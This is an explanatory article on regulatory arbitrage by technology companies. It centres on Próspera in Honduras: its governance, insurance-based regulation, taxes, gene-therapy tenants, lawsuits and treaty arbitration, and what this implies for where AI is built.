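# Technology companies moving abroad to escape regulation, and the effect on where AI is built

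## What it means to move abroad for looser rules

Regulatory arbitrage means placing a company, or one of its activities, where the rules are lighter to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. Multinational firms have long done it to save tax. Over the past two decades, some Silicon Valley founders and investors have done it to get around rules on medicine, finance, copyright and, lately, artificial intelligence. They have backed privately run towns with their own commercial law, moved a head office or a single experiment to another country, or warned a government that they would leave if it passed a certain bill. Legislators now often hear such warnings when they discuss binding rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. How seriously to take the warnings depends on how much light regulation matters to AI developers compared with their other needs, above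 all chips, electricity, capital, staff and paying customers.

Legal scholars use the term "regulatory arbitrage" more broadly, and *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) collects their definitions. Victor Fleischer defines it as exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a deal and its legal treatment. In his example, a company incorporates in Bermuda for the lower tax without changing its business, although its shareholders could supervise it most easily as a Delaware corporation. Annelise Riles separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits a difference between the laws of two places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits a difference between two legal labels. Only the jurisdictional kind involves moving something across a border. Uber practised the categorical kind when it treated its drivers as contractors and so avoided the cost of employing them.

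### What can move

When a company is said to have moved abroad, it may have moved its legal headquarters, its founders and staff, one regulated activity, or its compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), or it may have switched to serving customers in another country. Each of these can happen without the others.

A company can easily move its headquarters on paper without requiring its users to move, as with Kazaa, a program for sharing music files. Scandinavian entrepreneurs founded Kazaa in the Netherlands. After litigation there, Pollman recounts, they sold it to a company that had incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state without a copyright law.

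People are harder to move, because they have families and visas and like certain cities. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British organisation for start-ups, 43 per cent of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article that disputes the case for loosening AI rules, cites the figure as one of the industry's warnings of a brain drain. The figure measures intentions rather than actual moves. Tech Nation also linked the departures to shortages of AI specialists and of money for growing companies, and repealing an AI law would not provide either.

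A company can move a single activity abroad and keep everything else at home. A biotechnology firm might run one drug trial in a permissive zone such as Próspera in Honduras. An AI developer might do a training run, the long computation that produces a model, in a country whose copyright law allows it.

Data centres are hardly ever moved once built. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an OpenAI analysis that put the possible cost of one five-gigawatt data centre at $100 billion, so companies mainly have to decide where to build the next one. In its *Response to UK copyright consultation*, OpenAI argued that investment in AI infrastructure is possible only where laws clearly support research and development. It was asking for a copyright exception at the time, which is a reason to read the claim as lobbying as well as a forecast.

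Finally, a company can change whom it serves, or the law under which it serves them. Before the EU's privacy regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. Some products barely have a location. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) describes initial coin offerings (public sales of new digital tokens) as mobile by design, so that an issuer could move a sale from the United States to Europe at potentially low cost.

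### Rules that stay behind and rules that follow

A hypothetical company offers a chatbot that answers medical questions. Its registered office is in Northland, and it has 100,000 subscribers, 70,000 of them in Northland and the rest in Southland. Northland's audit law requires every company with a registered office there to pay for a yearly audit of its software. Northland's testing law requires anyone who offers a medical chatbot to people in Northland to have it tested first, wherever the company has its office. Southland has neither law.

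The company moves its registered office to Southland. Northland no longer requires it to be audited, because that duty applied only to companies registered there. The testing law still applies because the company has 70,000 subscribers in Northland, and it can lawfully avoid the law only by giving them up, along with 70 per cent of its business. A law like this is a market-access rule, which applies to anyone who sells or operates in a place, wherever they are based.

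If Northland also bans training medical models on patient records within its borders, a company can't escape the ban by moving its registered office abroad while its servers keep running in Northland. It has to move the training, which it can do without moving the office.

Copyright resembles the training ban. The UK government wrote in a consultation paper that copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so developers who train abroad have no duty to respect rights under UK law. The EU relies on market-access rules. *Whither Territoriality* (2014) describes how the EU nominally ties its conditions to its own territory while setting norms that reach far beyond it. The legal scholar Joanne Scott has called this method "territorial extension". Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, covers providers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or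 not they are established there.

### Who makes the law, and who can take it back

Companies that want different rules can look for a country that already has them, or they can try to get new ones written for a particular piece of land. Three arrangements of the second kind are often loosely called "startup cities" or "freedom cities", though they differ a good deal in who holds power.

An ordinary special economic zone is an area inside a country with its own tax, customs or business rules, which the national government writes and can withdraw. Shenzhen, the Chinese city beside Hong Kong, grew under market rules from a thinly populated area to about 15 million people, but its administrators answered to the Chinese government.

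A charter city is a new city with the power to make many of its own laws, under a charter from the country it lies in (the host state). The American economist Paul Romer came up with the idea. *Success and the City* (Fuller and Romer, 2012) describes a special economic zone on a much larger scale, with some 1,000 square kilometres of empty land, about the size of Hong Kong or Singapore, and new rules for everything that a modern city and market need. The design makes it hard for the host state to take back the charter. Under a Honduran law of 2011 that drew on the idea, a later Congress could alter the powers of the zone's supervisory commission only with a two-thirds majority and the consent of the zone's residents in a referendum. The chief justice of Mauritius agreed in principle that the Mauritian supreme court would hear appeals. Honduras's own Supreme Court nevertheless ruled the arrangement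 unconstitutional in October 2012.

A network state, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's term, begins as an online community that gathers members first, then acquires land and seeks recognition as a state. Until a government grants that recognition, the community has only house rules that its members accept by contract, and its land is subject to the law of the surrounding country. That country has granted no special status that it would need to revoke, so it can simply enforce its ordinary statutes.

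### From a foreign guarantor to private investors

Romer originally proposed charter cities as a way to reduce poverty, and technology companies hardly figured in the proposal. In the TED talk *Why the world needs charter cities*, Romer (2009) described a president who wanted to let the electricity company charge enough to make new connections worthwhile. Businesses and consumers who benefited from the subsidised price protested, and the price stayed the same. To get around such deadlocks, Romer proposed writing better rules for an empty site and letting people move there if they liked them. A village would be too small for the experiment, and a nation would be too big because the rules would apply to everyone, including people who would rather hold back and watch.

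The charter city proposal was unusual in using a second country as guarantor. *Why charter cities have failed* (Devpolicy, 2019) describes a bargain in which the host provides land and citizens who want work, and the second country provides the capital to build the city and earns a return. In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, Romer (2010) argues for involving a second government because people who finance ports and power lines need promises that hold for decades. Some poor countries cannot make such promises credibly, but a partner country with a better record can. In the talk, Romer gave the example of Canada taking over the American enclave at Guantánamo Bay and running it as a Hong Kong for Cuba.

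The development economist Lant Pritchett, writing in Cato Unbound (2018), argued that a government able to keep a promise of autonomy to a separate city should also be able to fix its national institutions directly, which would leave it little need for the city. If it can't keep the promise, it needs another sovereign to guarantee it, and must cede sovereignty over a significant part of its territory to get that guarantee.

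In practice no guarantor came forward. Madagascar's president had shown interest, but he also supported leasing farmland to the Korean company Daewoo. According to Devpolicy, violent protests over the lease ended his presidency and the charter city's prospects. Canada declined to act as guarantor in Honduras. Romer withdrew from the Honduran project in 2012, saying he lacked the powers and information to oversee it. According to Resilience's *Charter Cities Attempting to Create a New Atlantis* (2025), worries about sovereignty and the lack of willing partner states then pushed the model towards private developers, who hoped to profit from good government. Honduras passed a new law for self-governing zones, the ZEDEs, in 2013.

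Patri Friedman, a former Google employee and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 to build communities that would float in international waters. The PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel provided early money. According to Cato Unbound's summary of the reasoning, people could start governments from scratch at sea, where the successful forms would attract residents and the others would fail. Friedman later told fDi Intelligence, a magazine on foreign investment, that for years "all we had was failure". In December 2019, with Thiel's support, he launched Pronomos Capital, a $10 million venture fund for new cities on land. Its early portfolio held companies with plans for West Africa, southern Nigeria and Bhutan. fDi Intelligence reported that the fund had no stake in Próspera, but Resilience later listed Pronomos among Próspera's backers.

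By this point the scheme no longer included a foreign state, which Romer had relied on to make the host country keep its promises. Private investors had to find another way to enforce those promises, and some turned to investment treaties.

In the Mercatus Center's *The Economist on Innovation Arbitrage*, policy analyst Adam Thierer defines "innovation arbitrage" as the movement of ideas, innovations or operations to places with a legal environment "more hospitable to entrepreneurial activity". This is the same conduct as regulatory arbitrage, but Thierer's term implies approval, while most legal writers treat the practice as a problem to solve.

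### The argument over competing jurisdictions

Supporters hold that governments, like companies, improve when they have rivals. Fuller and Romer observe that groups of every size, from firms to nations, have great trouble agreeing to change their own rules. They argue that competition between jurisdictions "can be a powerful source of human progress", especially when new jurisdictions can enter. Friedman suggests thinking of "countries as firms and citizens as customers."

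He also argues, more cautiously, that because so many people depend on a national government, sweeping changes to it are dangerous and risky reforms should start somewhere small. Romer offers a modest precedent in Stockholm's charge for driving into the city centre at busy hours. Most residents opposed it beforehand, but after a seven-month trial 52 per cent voted to keep it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities says charter cities could benefit the whole world through this kind of learning, as well as bringing growth to the city and its surroundings and giving the host country reforms to copy.

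China is the supporters' main example, but it fits state-run zones better than private ones. The Chinese government created Shenzhen, supervised it and could have closed it. When a reader raised the Chinese zones, the writer at Devpolicy replied that the big difference was whether there was a foreign guarantor. Stockholm's trial ended in a vote by the people who had lived through it.

Critics object that the private zones lack that vote. In *Inside Silicon Valley's dream of capitalism untethered from democracy*, the historian Slobodian (2023) sees in Próspera "the dream of capitalism without democracy" and quotes a Honduran fisherman who said that the project let investors "kidnap the state". Romer had foreseen the charge of colonialism and answered that colonialism was bad because it involved coercion and condescension, while nobody has to live in a charter city. Slobodian still calls the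 plan "colonialism by consent, occupation by invitation".

Romer's answer works well for the people who move in, but it does little for neighbours or for people elsewhere who are affected by the activity. If a lightly supervised drug trial goes wrong, the patient may fly home and need treatment in a hospital that had no part in it. An AI model can cause harm in countries that had no say over its training. Pollman argues that legal planning can become a public problem when an activity affects a jurisdiction that can no longer regulate it. Firms that cannot move are also worse off. The UK government complained that small British AI companies were at a disadvantage because they could not train overseas, while large developers could. Defenders of charter cities reply that revenue sharing gives the host country part of the gains, but this does not help anyone outside the host country.

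Both camps tend to write as if companies could choose rules one at a time. Pollman doubts it, and asks why, with so many differences between the world's laws, there is not far more arbitrage than there is. Her explanation is that laws come in bundles, together with talent, investors and a way of life. Facebook had managed user data from Ireland because of the low corporate tax there, and then found that European privacy law came with the Irish address. Amazon invited cities across the United States to bid for its second headquarters, received lucrative offers, and chose the Washington and New York areas, two of the most expensive in the country. (It soon dropped New York after a public outcry.)

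*Mutually Assured Deregulation* draws on the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets than to digital regulation. Because bankruptcy and immigration law are also rules, her argument is consistent with companies moving because of law, but it treats privacy and competition statutes as much less important reasons.

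### Texas is not abroad

Thierer's term also covers moves within one country, and most of the places named in the *Economist* article he quotes are American cities, such as Miami, Phoenix and Pittsburgh. American states compete on rules. Arizona and California were the first to allow driverless cars on public roads, and they drew most of the companies developing them.

A company that moves from California to Texas swaps one set of state taxes and laws for another but stays under the same federal government. Its staff need no visas, it raises money in the same capital market, and Congress can still regulate it. California's market-access rules still apply to whatever it sells to Californians. A move to Singapore or Honduras takes a company, or a part of it, out from under the federal government, which could have overruled both states.

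To understand a move abroad for looser rules, one has to establish what moved, which rules the company escaped and which still applied, how the governments at both ends responded, and whether something other than the rules would explain the choice just as well. Amazon's delivery drones are a fairly clear example. When Amazon announced the service in 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration restricted unmanned flight and kept companies waiting a long time for test permits. Amazon moved only its drone research, to Canada, just over the border, and to the United Kingdom. It no longer needed American permits for those tests, but any delivery to an American customer would still have needed American approval. The rules do seem to explain the move, since Amazon had its engineers, money and largest market at home. In 2018 Congress ordered the agency to regulate drones according to risk. Pollman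 judges that by then other countries had the first-mover advantage and had already attracted key innovators.

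## How Próspera makes its own rules and which companies used them

Próspera, on the island of Roatán, is one of Honduras's self-governing zones, known as ZEDEs. A clinic there can choose to follow Canadian health regulations, whereas Amazon had to go to Canada to test its drones under Canadian rules. The clinic can also propose its own regulations, or follow none and accept heavier liability if it injures someone. Honduras's Congress repealed the law behind the ZEDEs in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera's managers hold that treaties protect the zone and have continued to operate it.

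### Who writes the rules

Honduras Próspera Inc., a Delaware corporation with its main office in Washington, set up the zone and runs it through affiliates. Its founder and chief executive, Erick Brimen, emigrated from Venezuela to the United States and worked in finance. The zone began with 4.7 acres in December 2017 and had grown to about 1,000 acres by early 2022, more than a third of them near La Ceiba on the mainland. The zone is legally a public body separate from the company, and Próspera compares it to a municipality in its FAQ.

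Under Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws* (2019), a nine-member council approves the rules. One seat belongs to the Technical Secretary, the zone's highest official. The company chooses four members. Residents are meant to choose the other four, but landowners choose two of them until the zone is as dense as a city. Until August 2025, landowners had one vote per square metre, so the owner of a one-hectare plot had 10,000 votes.

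A new rule needs six votes, two-thirds of all nine seats. The company chooses four members, who can block any rule by voting together because the other five can't reach six. Próspera ZEDE's official gazette currently lists only seven members, and residents chose none of them. Empty seats still count toward the threshold, so the company's four members need two of the other three to pass a rule.

The Technical Secretary may not be much of a check. Candidates for the post must first sign an agreement with the company that commits them to the charter. The current secretary, Jorge Constantino Colindres, was previously the company's deputy general counsel, according to Minicircle's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a biotechnology firm that worked in the zone. The charter also lets council members own shares in the company, and doesn't treat this as a conflict of interest if the ownership is public.

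Brimen (2026), in *Honduras Próspera*, defends the company's seats as a counterweight to short-term politics. He adds that residents can repeal any rule by direct vote once the zone has 10,000 of them. The company also relies on consent, since everyone who joins the zone signs a contract with it, the Agreement of Coexistence. Residents would therefore get most of the votes that Slobodian criticises the zone for lacking, but only after it has grown a great deal.

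A national oversight committee, known by its Spanish initials CAMP, can reject the zone's statutes within 60 days and its more detailed regulations within 15. If it doesn't respond, the rule takes effect. Many rules took effect this way. Próspera ZEDE's list of statutes shows that the zone sent CAMP its land title law on 1 April 2019 and that the law was automatically approved 60 days later, on 31 May. CAMP expressly approved a few, including the tax statute. NACLA's 2021 article *A Private Government in Honduras Moves Forward* counted nine US citizens and four Hondurans on the committee, which fills its own vacancies. Minicircle cites a Bloomberg report from early 2025 in which some members said that nobody had consulted them in years.

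### What stays under Honduran law

Honduras's constitution, treaties and criminal law still apply in Próspera. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera*, a 2021 account by an American blogger, notes that these include laws against abortion, euthanasia and most gun ownership. The zone makes its own commercial, civil, labour and environmental law. For contracts and injuries it uses the Roatán Common Law Code, which its drafters adapted from American model codes.

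Some of these local rules are stricter than the national ones. Employers must pay at least 10 per cent more than the Honduran minimum wage, and 90 per cent of labourers must be Honduran. The main advantages for companies are that they can start without official permission and avoid most of their tax.

Próspera ZEDE's *Arbitration Statute 2019* requires certain disputes to go to arbitration, in which private judges decide the case and the parties have to accept the result. Cases go to the Próspera Arbitration Center, whose panel includes retired judges from Arizona, unless a contract names another forum. Brimen says that local rules require the centre to settle many cases within 60 days, while Honduran courts take about 20 months on average. It is unclear how independent the centre is from the company that runs Próspera, because Minicircle believes that company's general counsel set it up.

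### How a firm picks its regulation

A firm must first pass a background check and sign the Agreement of Coexistence. Standard registration costs $130 a year. Many firms can then begin operating because the zone doesn't regulate their industries. They are subject to common law, which lets them act freely unless they wrongfully injure someone.

Firms in finance, health, construction, food, energy and several other industries have a further step. They can adopt the rules of Honduras or of an approved foreign country, as if they were working there. *Regulatory Environment*, by Daniel Frazee, who was Próspera's chief operating officer, calls this a regulatory election. The health list in Frazee's *Health Industry Regulation* has 34 entries, including the United States, Estonia, Dubai and El Salvador. The firm notifies the zone's service provider, an affiliate of the company, and states its choice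 in its contracts.

If none of these suits the firm, it can write its own regulation, which may combine pieces of several countries' rules. The firm has to show that its text protects people's legal rights at least as well as the alternatives, and the council then votes on it. Próspera's guide to these petitions lists as an advantage that CAMP has only 15 days to object.

A firm that makes no choice operates under common law alone. If it wrongfully injures a customer, it owes three times the damage plus the customer's legal fees. Its owners and directors become personally liable up to their last year's pay or the amount they invested, whichever is greater. Frazee recommends this default only for firms in especially safe lines of work or with expertise in avoiding harm.

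Whatever it chooses, a firm in a regulated industry must buy insurance, and the insurer does much of the work of a government inspector. Frazee writes that regulators in Próspera are "insurance providers, not bureaucratic agencies". According to Frazee's *Regulatory Insurance Explained*, a new firm quickly gets an interim policy and can start operating. While the interim policy applies, the insurer may inspect the firm and can suspend it at its own discretion. Once the insurer knows the risks better, it drafts a final policy with terms specific to the firm, and after that it needs a reason to intervene.

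### A gene-therapy clinic, from registration to injury

A hypothetical clinic wants to sell an injection that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that helps muscles grow. No country on the zone's list has approved the injection. If the clinic chose American rules, it would face the requirements it came to Roatán to avoid. The zone has two health regulations of its own, but Próspera describes one as heavily influenced by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) standards. The clinic decides to operate under common law alone.

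The clinic must tell each patient which rules it follows and get the patient's informed consent. Otherwise, an arbitrator will presume that the injection was battery. Its staff may not call themselves doctors or surgeons, because the zone reserves these titles for people working under foreign or custom regulations. The clinic buys the required $500,000 of insurance from the zone's own insurer, which may charge at most $7,080 a year. It opens under an interim policy.

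A patient then suffers $200,000 worth of harm through the clinic's fault. The arbitrator triples this to $600,000 and adds legal fees. The insurer pays $500,000, and the clinic owes the remaining $100,000 plus the fees. If the clinic can't pay, the patient can pursue a founder who invested $1 million. If the clinic had followed an approved regulation in good faith, it would have owed only the $200,000, and the insurance would have covered all of it.

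The clinic still cannot legally sell its injection in Texas, because the FDA's approval rules apply to any company selling drugs in the United States. Its American customers have to fly to Roatán.

### Whether an insurer can replace a regulator

The idea behind the scheme is that an insurer who pays for injuries has good reason to inspect its customers and charge the dangerous ones more. For that to work, the insurer needs some independence and the freedom to set prices, but Próspera's insurer has little of either.

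The only insurer so far seems to be Próspera Insurance Company, which belongs to the same group as the zone's service provider. Próspera's guide for businesses reported that no other insurer had entered the market by August 2023, and Minicircle believes that none ever did. The group earns fees from new firms and hopes to profit as their arrival raises land values, so it has a reason to be lenient with them.

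The price cap also weakens the scheme. At $7,080 a year for $500,000 of cover, the insurer loses money if a clinic uses up its cover more than about once in 70 years. That price may be reasonable for a dentist, but the insurer cannot raise it to match the risk of an untried gene therapy. It can only inspect the business, set conditions or suspend it.

Triple damages and personal liability plausibly make clinics careful about harms that show up quickly and have an obvious cause. But gene therapy could do harm years later, for example by contributing to a cancer, and the mandatory insurance policy covers only claims that patients file during its term. A patient who fell ill long after the clinic had closed might have no one to collect damages from.

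### What a company pays in tax

The charter caps income tax at 10 per cent, but effective rates are lower because only part of income is taxable, according to Próspera's tax guide. Companies are taxed on a tenth of their gross income, so they pay an effective rate of 1 per cent. Individuals are taxed on half of their income, so they pay 5 per cent. Retail sales tax is calculated in the same way and comes to 2.5 per cent. The guide lists the 1 per cent land tax as suspended.

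If the clinic takes in $1 million in a year and spends $800,000, its income tax is 10 per cent of $100,000, or $10,000, which is 5 per cent of its actual profit. If it had spent $1.1 million and lost money, it would still owe $10,000, since costs don't affect the tax. Assuming its treatments count as retail sales, it also pays $25,000 in sales tax. An employee who earns $100,000 pays another $5,000, which brings the total to $40,000.

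Honduras's share is 12 per cent, or $4,800. According to Astral Codex Ten, the private service provider and the zone's government split the rest equally, which would give each $17,600. Honduras may not receive its share soon, because the charter puts that money in escrow if anyone brings claims against the country over events in Próspera. The company's own arbitration claim against Honduras may have met that condition.

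The zone also offers individuals a flat tax of $5,000 a year in place of income tax, which saves money for anyone earning more than $100,000 there. To qualify, they must register a business, visit for seven consecutive days and have no tax residence anywhere else. According to IMI Daily's *All You Need to Know About Próspera's New $5,000 Lump-Sum Tax Program*, US citizens cannot join because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

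### The medical companies

The zone's best-known tenant is Minicircle, an Austin, Texas, company developing a follistatin gene therapy much like the one in the example. Its chief executive, Mac Davis, searched worldwide for more flexible rules because American clinical trials can be too expensive for a start-up. Minicircle registered in Próspera in May 2021, moving one activity there and keeping its head office in Austin. Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade magazine, describes a registered Phase I trial, the first and usually smallest stage of human testing, with one site in Próspera and one in Austin. The Austin site would be subject to American rules.

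In 2023, Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur known for spending heavily on trying to slow his own ageing, had the follistatin injection, which was priced at $25,000 and which the FDA had not approved. Próspera has used his treatment in its advertising. Minicircle lists more lean mass, less body fat and a lower "epigenetic age" (an estimate of ageing based on chemical marks on DNA) as potential benefits. Johnson's case is weak evidence for any of them, because he uses many other treatments and nobody can know how he would have fared without the injection. Christin Glorioso, a neuroscientist and physician, said there was no evidence that such drugs work and feared they would give someone cancer or liver failure.

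Unlimited Bio, a second gene-therapy company, began selling a treatment within six months of incorporating in the zone. The treatment is meant to grow new blood vessels, and Russia approved it in 2011 for poor circulation in the legs. Ivan Morgunov, the company's chief executive, credits that approval for the quick start. Russia is not on Frazee's list of approved countries, so the company presumably relied on one of the other routes as well. It also planned a trial combining the treatment with follistatin in healthy people over 45, with the first doses in January 2026 and results by April. The trial would measure markers linked to ageing, which can be observed sooner than effects on lifespan.

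Other gene-therapy developers told Pharmaceutical Technology that they had doubts. Lubor Gaal, Circio's finance chief, said that combining such therapies "sounds like science fiction" because a single one already has many problems. Miguel Forte, who heads Kiji Therapeutics and the field's international society, did not rule out combinations but wanted well-controlled regulators to oversee research on ageing. Both men work for companies that go through the ordinary approval process, so they have experience of it and perhaps an interest in defending it.

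The more serious limit is that regulators elsewhere may not accept the zone's trials. Morgunov does not believe that American or European regulators would approve his therapies on data from Próspera. Thibault Serlet, a consultant who once worked as Brimen's assistant, expects the zone to serve medical tourists rather than prepare drugs for approval abroad. Most of Unlimited's patients already come from outside Honduras. Próspera's marketing compares the $300,000 cost of reaching the market there with $300 million through the FDA, but only the FDA route gives companies access to patients in the United States.

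Other health businesses have offered stem-cell treatments, weight-loss injections and electronic implants. The zone's managers want more such businesses. In the zone's newsletter, The Prosperity Press (2026), they described a plan for a $40 million biotechnology campus and said in February that two more companies were discussing clinical trials.

### Crypto, robots and very little AI

Próspera accepts bitcoin for taxes and fees, and it has hosted crypto conferences. In January 2025, Brian Armstrong, head of the American crypto exchange Coinbase, said the exchange's venture arm would invest in the project. The zone has therefore attracted crypto money and visitors, but this does not mean that crypto companies have moved their operations there.

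The financial firm with the best-documented history was Seshat Bank. Its founder, Sean Pawley, proposed a regulation for his own bank, and the council approved it in January 2022. According to a case study the company published, Seshat went from raising capital to opening in less than five months, and Pawley said it got its licence "absurdly quickly". The bank later closed, and at least one depositor says it never got its money back.

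In technology, the company mentions a drone delivery business and a robotic factory that makes wooden building parts. There is little sign of AI developers. The Prosperity Press' *May in Próspera* (2026) announced that the zone was "exploring" a scheme under which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could form companies, pay taxes and gradually acquire legal personality. The proposal might interest firms that already have an AI product, but it offers no chips, power or capital to a company that wants to train a model. Such a company might not need special permission in Próspera anyway, because Frazee's table of industries that must carry extra insurance doesn't list software.

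### Firms on paper and people on the island

In March 2026, according to Brimen, Próspera had 483 registered companies or other legal entities and 2,399 residents, of whom 255 were physical residents. The others were e-residents, who can register and do business but may visit only temporarily. Of these, 1,722 held the free, limited kind of e-residency. The zone's school had 53 pupils.

| | August 2024 | March 2026 |
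|---|---|---|
| Physical residents | 79 | 255 |
| E-residents | 443 | 422 |
| Limited e-residents | 1,271 | 1,722 |
| Registered legal entities | 230 | 483 |

All the figures in the table come from the company. They show fast growth from a small base, and the number of physical residents more than tripled. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2021 that the company forecast 10,000 residents by 2025, and the number is still far below that.

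The number of registered entities is a poor guide to how many businesses operate on the island, since Próspera advertises that anyone can form a company online in six clicks and receive it within 24 hours. The type of registration is not a reliable sign of physical presence either, since Minicircle was formally an e-resident but rented an office across the hall from Brimen's. Pharmaceutical Technology reported more than 300 companies but also did not say how many were physically present.

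Próspera's jobs are even harder to count. The company credits the ZEDE law with nearly 4,000 jobs for Hondurans and more than $150 million of investment, but does not divide these totals among the three zones Honduras had under the law. At least one of the other zones was also small. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, reports that Ciudad Morazán had 200 residents in 2023, against a plan for 9,000.

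The company reports raising more than $120 million for itself from nearly 100 investors, most of whom it does not name. It denies that Peter Thiel, Sam Altman or Marc Andreessen founded or backed the zone, and says that no investor with more than 5 per cent has a known affiliation with any of them. Astral Codex Ten reported that the company received some money from Pronomos, a venture fund that Thiel supported. A small stake held through the fund would be consistent with the statement about 5 per cent, but not with the denial that Thiel backed the zone.

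### The lawsuits in American courts

Since December 2025 two former allies have taken the project's leaders to court in the United States. One of them, the Senegalese entrepreneur Magatte Wade, led the effort to persuade African governments to adopt similar zones until she resigned in September 2025. WeeTracker's *Controversial Libertarian 'Startup City' Project Sued By Former Exec* (2026) reports that she sued for defamation in a federal court in Wyoming. She alleges that Brimen and other executives falsely told her business contacts that she had committed crimes and tried to embezzle more than a million dollars. The suit could make expansion harder because she had built many of the project's relationships in Africa, though it does not concern the zone's regulations.

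Minicircle's suit, filed in Delaware on 25 August 2026, directly concerns the regulations. The company had trouble finding a bank for its work in Próspera and opened an account at Seshat in August 2023. It says it chose the bank because executives had praised it and assured Davis that the zone's financial regulator was supervising it. The bank's custom regulation looked strict as written, requiring $10 million in capital, quarterly financial statements and yearly audits. Two of the company's executives sat on the council that approved it.

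In July 2024, after Pawley had decided to close the bank, Davis met Colindres and a supervisor from the regulator. Minicircle alleges that they told Davis the bank was solvent and insurance would cover any loss. In September Pawley produced a receipt for a transfer through a Hong Kong company, but the money never arrived. Próspera ZEDE's gazette later listed a declaration of the bank's forced liquidation.

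These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the same small group wrote the rules, promoted the bank and oversaw it, and supervision failed much as critics of the insurance model would expect. The insurance would have been too small in any case, because the zone required a financial firm to carry cover of only $500,000 or 7 per cent of the funds it handled in a year, whichever was less, and Minicircle values its dispute at more than $1 million.

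Minicircle also argues in the suit that because the Honduran Supreme Court retroactively annulled the zone's legal framework in 2024, neither the zone nor its service provider ever legally existed, and the Delaware corporation was therefore responsible all along. Minicircle went to Roatán for lighter rules and is now asking a court in its home country to enforce the rules it was promised.

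## Honduras against Próspera: repeal, court ruling and arbitration

Honduras Próspera Inc., the company that runs Próspera, disputes the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that Minicircle relies on. In its main written pleading before an international tribunal, the *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), the company argues that Honduras promised, partly through investment treaties, to keep the zone's rules stable for 50 years and must either restore them or pay $1.63 billion.

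### Two laws and a change of judges

In October 2012 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court struck down the 2011 law behind Honduras's first self-governing zones. That December, Congress dismissed four of the chamber's five judges. The immediate dispute was over a police law that the judges had rejected, but the four had also voted against the zones, while the judge who kept his seat had voted for them.

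Congress then amended three articles of the constitution and passed the ZEDE law, which it published in September 2013. A lawyer challenged the law in January 2014, and the Supreme Court upheld it that May. The tribunal hearing Próspera's case at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes (ICSID) recounts this history in its *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025).

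The company relies heavily on this 2014 approval and says the court repeated it twice. It also says that Castro's government later "stacked" the court that ruled the other way in 2024. But the 2014 approval came after Congress had removed the judges who opposed the first zones, so each side has reason to distrust the ruling the other cites.

### Repeal without instructions

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning to abolish the ZEDEs. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously for two decrees. One repealed the ZEDE law at once. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it needed a second two-thirds vote in the next session of Congress and never took effect. Honduras still had constitutional articles allowing ZEDEs, but no law to govern them and no instructions for those already operating. Próspera says it asked the government several times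 whether it would honour existing investors' rights and never got a clear answer.

In July 2021, before Castro took office, the rector of the national university filed the lawsuit that led to the 2024 ruling. In February 2024 a majority of the constitutional chamber found the whole regime unconstitutional. Because the vote was not unanimous, the case went to the full court, which reached the same result on 20 September.

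A court cannot ordinarily strike down part of the constitution itself. According to Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026), the judges reasoned that the 2013 amendments had damaged clauses that nobody may amend. In Honduras these include the clauses on the form of government and the national territory. Opponents of the ZEDEs believe such clauses exist to stop a temporary majority from giving away part of the state. The company complains that the court did for Castro what her allies lacked the votes to do in Congress.

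The court also made its ruling retroactive. The company behind Próspera says the judges acknowledged that they had never done this before. If the court had struck the law down only for the future, a business that registered in Próspera in 2021 could have argued that its registration was valid at the time. Under the actual ruling, the registry had no legal basis even then. The judges softened the effect with a passage protecting investment and property acquired in good faith and in line with the rules. In its memorial, the company calls this part of the ruling "nonsensical" because it seems to both protect and deny investors' rights.

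Honduras has not shut the zone, but national and local authorities have made it harder to do business there. The company complains that the tax authority would not process tax number requests from firms incorporated in Próspera, and that some customs officers refused to recognise the zone's customs office. In October 2024 the municipality of Roatán moved against a Texas outsourcing firm with 37 Honduran employees. La Prensa's *Próspera denuncia ataque ilegal contra empresa extranjera que opera bajo régimen Zede* reports both accounts of the dispute. The mayor, Ron McNab, said the firm had no operating permit and had paid no municipal taxes. Próspera replied that Congress had authorised a separate tax regime and that charging the firm local fees would itself be a crime. It also said a dozen police officers had tried to force their way in without a court order.

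### How a treaty with Kuwait might protect Americans

Under the ZEDE law, a repeal would not immediately affect investors who had signed a legal stability agreement. The law would stay in force for them for as long as the agreement specified, and for at least ten years. The company signed one in March 2021. According to the tribunal, its protection lasts until 15 January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever comes first. Congress repealed the law in April 2022, so on that wording the protection would end in April 2032.

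Ten years would not be enough for the company, whose financial plan runs to 2049. It claims 50 years of protection by combining two treaties. Shortly after passing the ZEDE law, Honduras signed an investment treaty with Kuwait, which the company says guarantees the stability of the ZEDE rules for 50 years. As an American company, it cannot use that treaty directly, but it can use CAFTA-DR, the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. CAFTA-DR has a most-favoured-nation clause, which bars Honduras from treating American investors worse than investors from other countries.

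If Honduras promised Kuwaiti hotel owners a tax rate of 5 per cent and charged American hotel owners 10 per cent, the Americans could use the CAFTA-DR clause to demand the lower rate. The company applies the same reasoning to legal stability, arguing that if Kuwaitis would get 50 years of it, Americans must too. The ZEDE law had a similar clause, which is little help if the law is void, but a Honduran court can't void CAFTA-DR.

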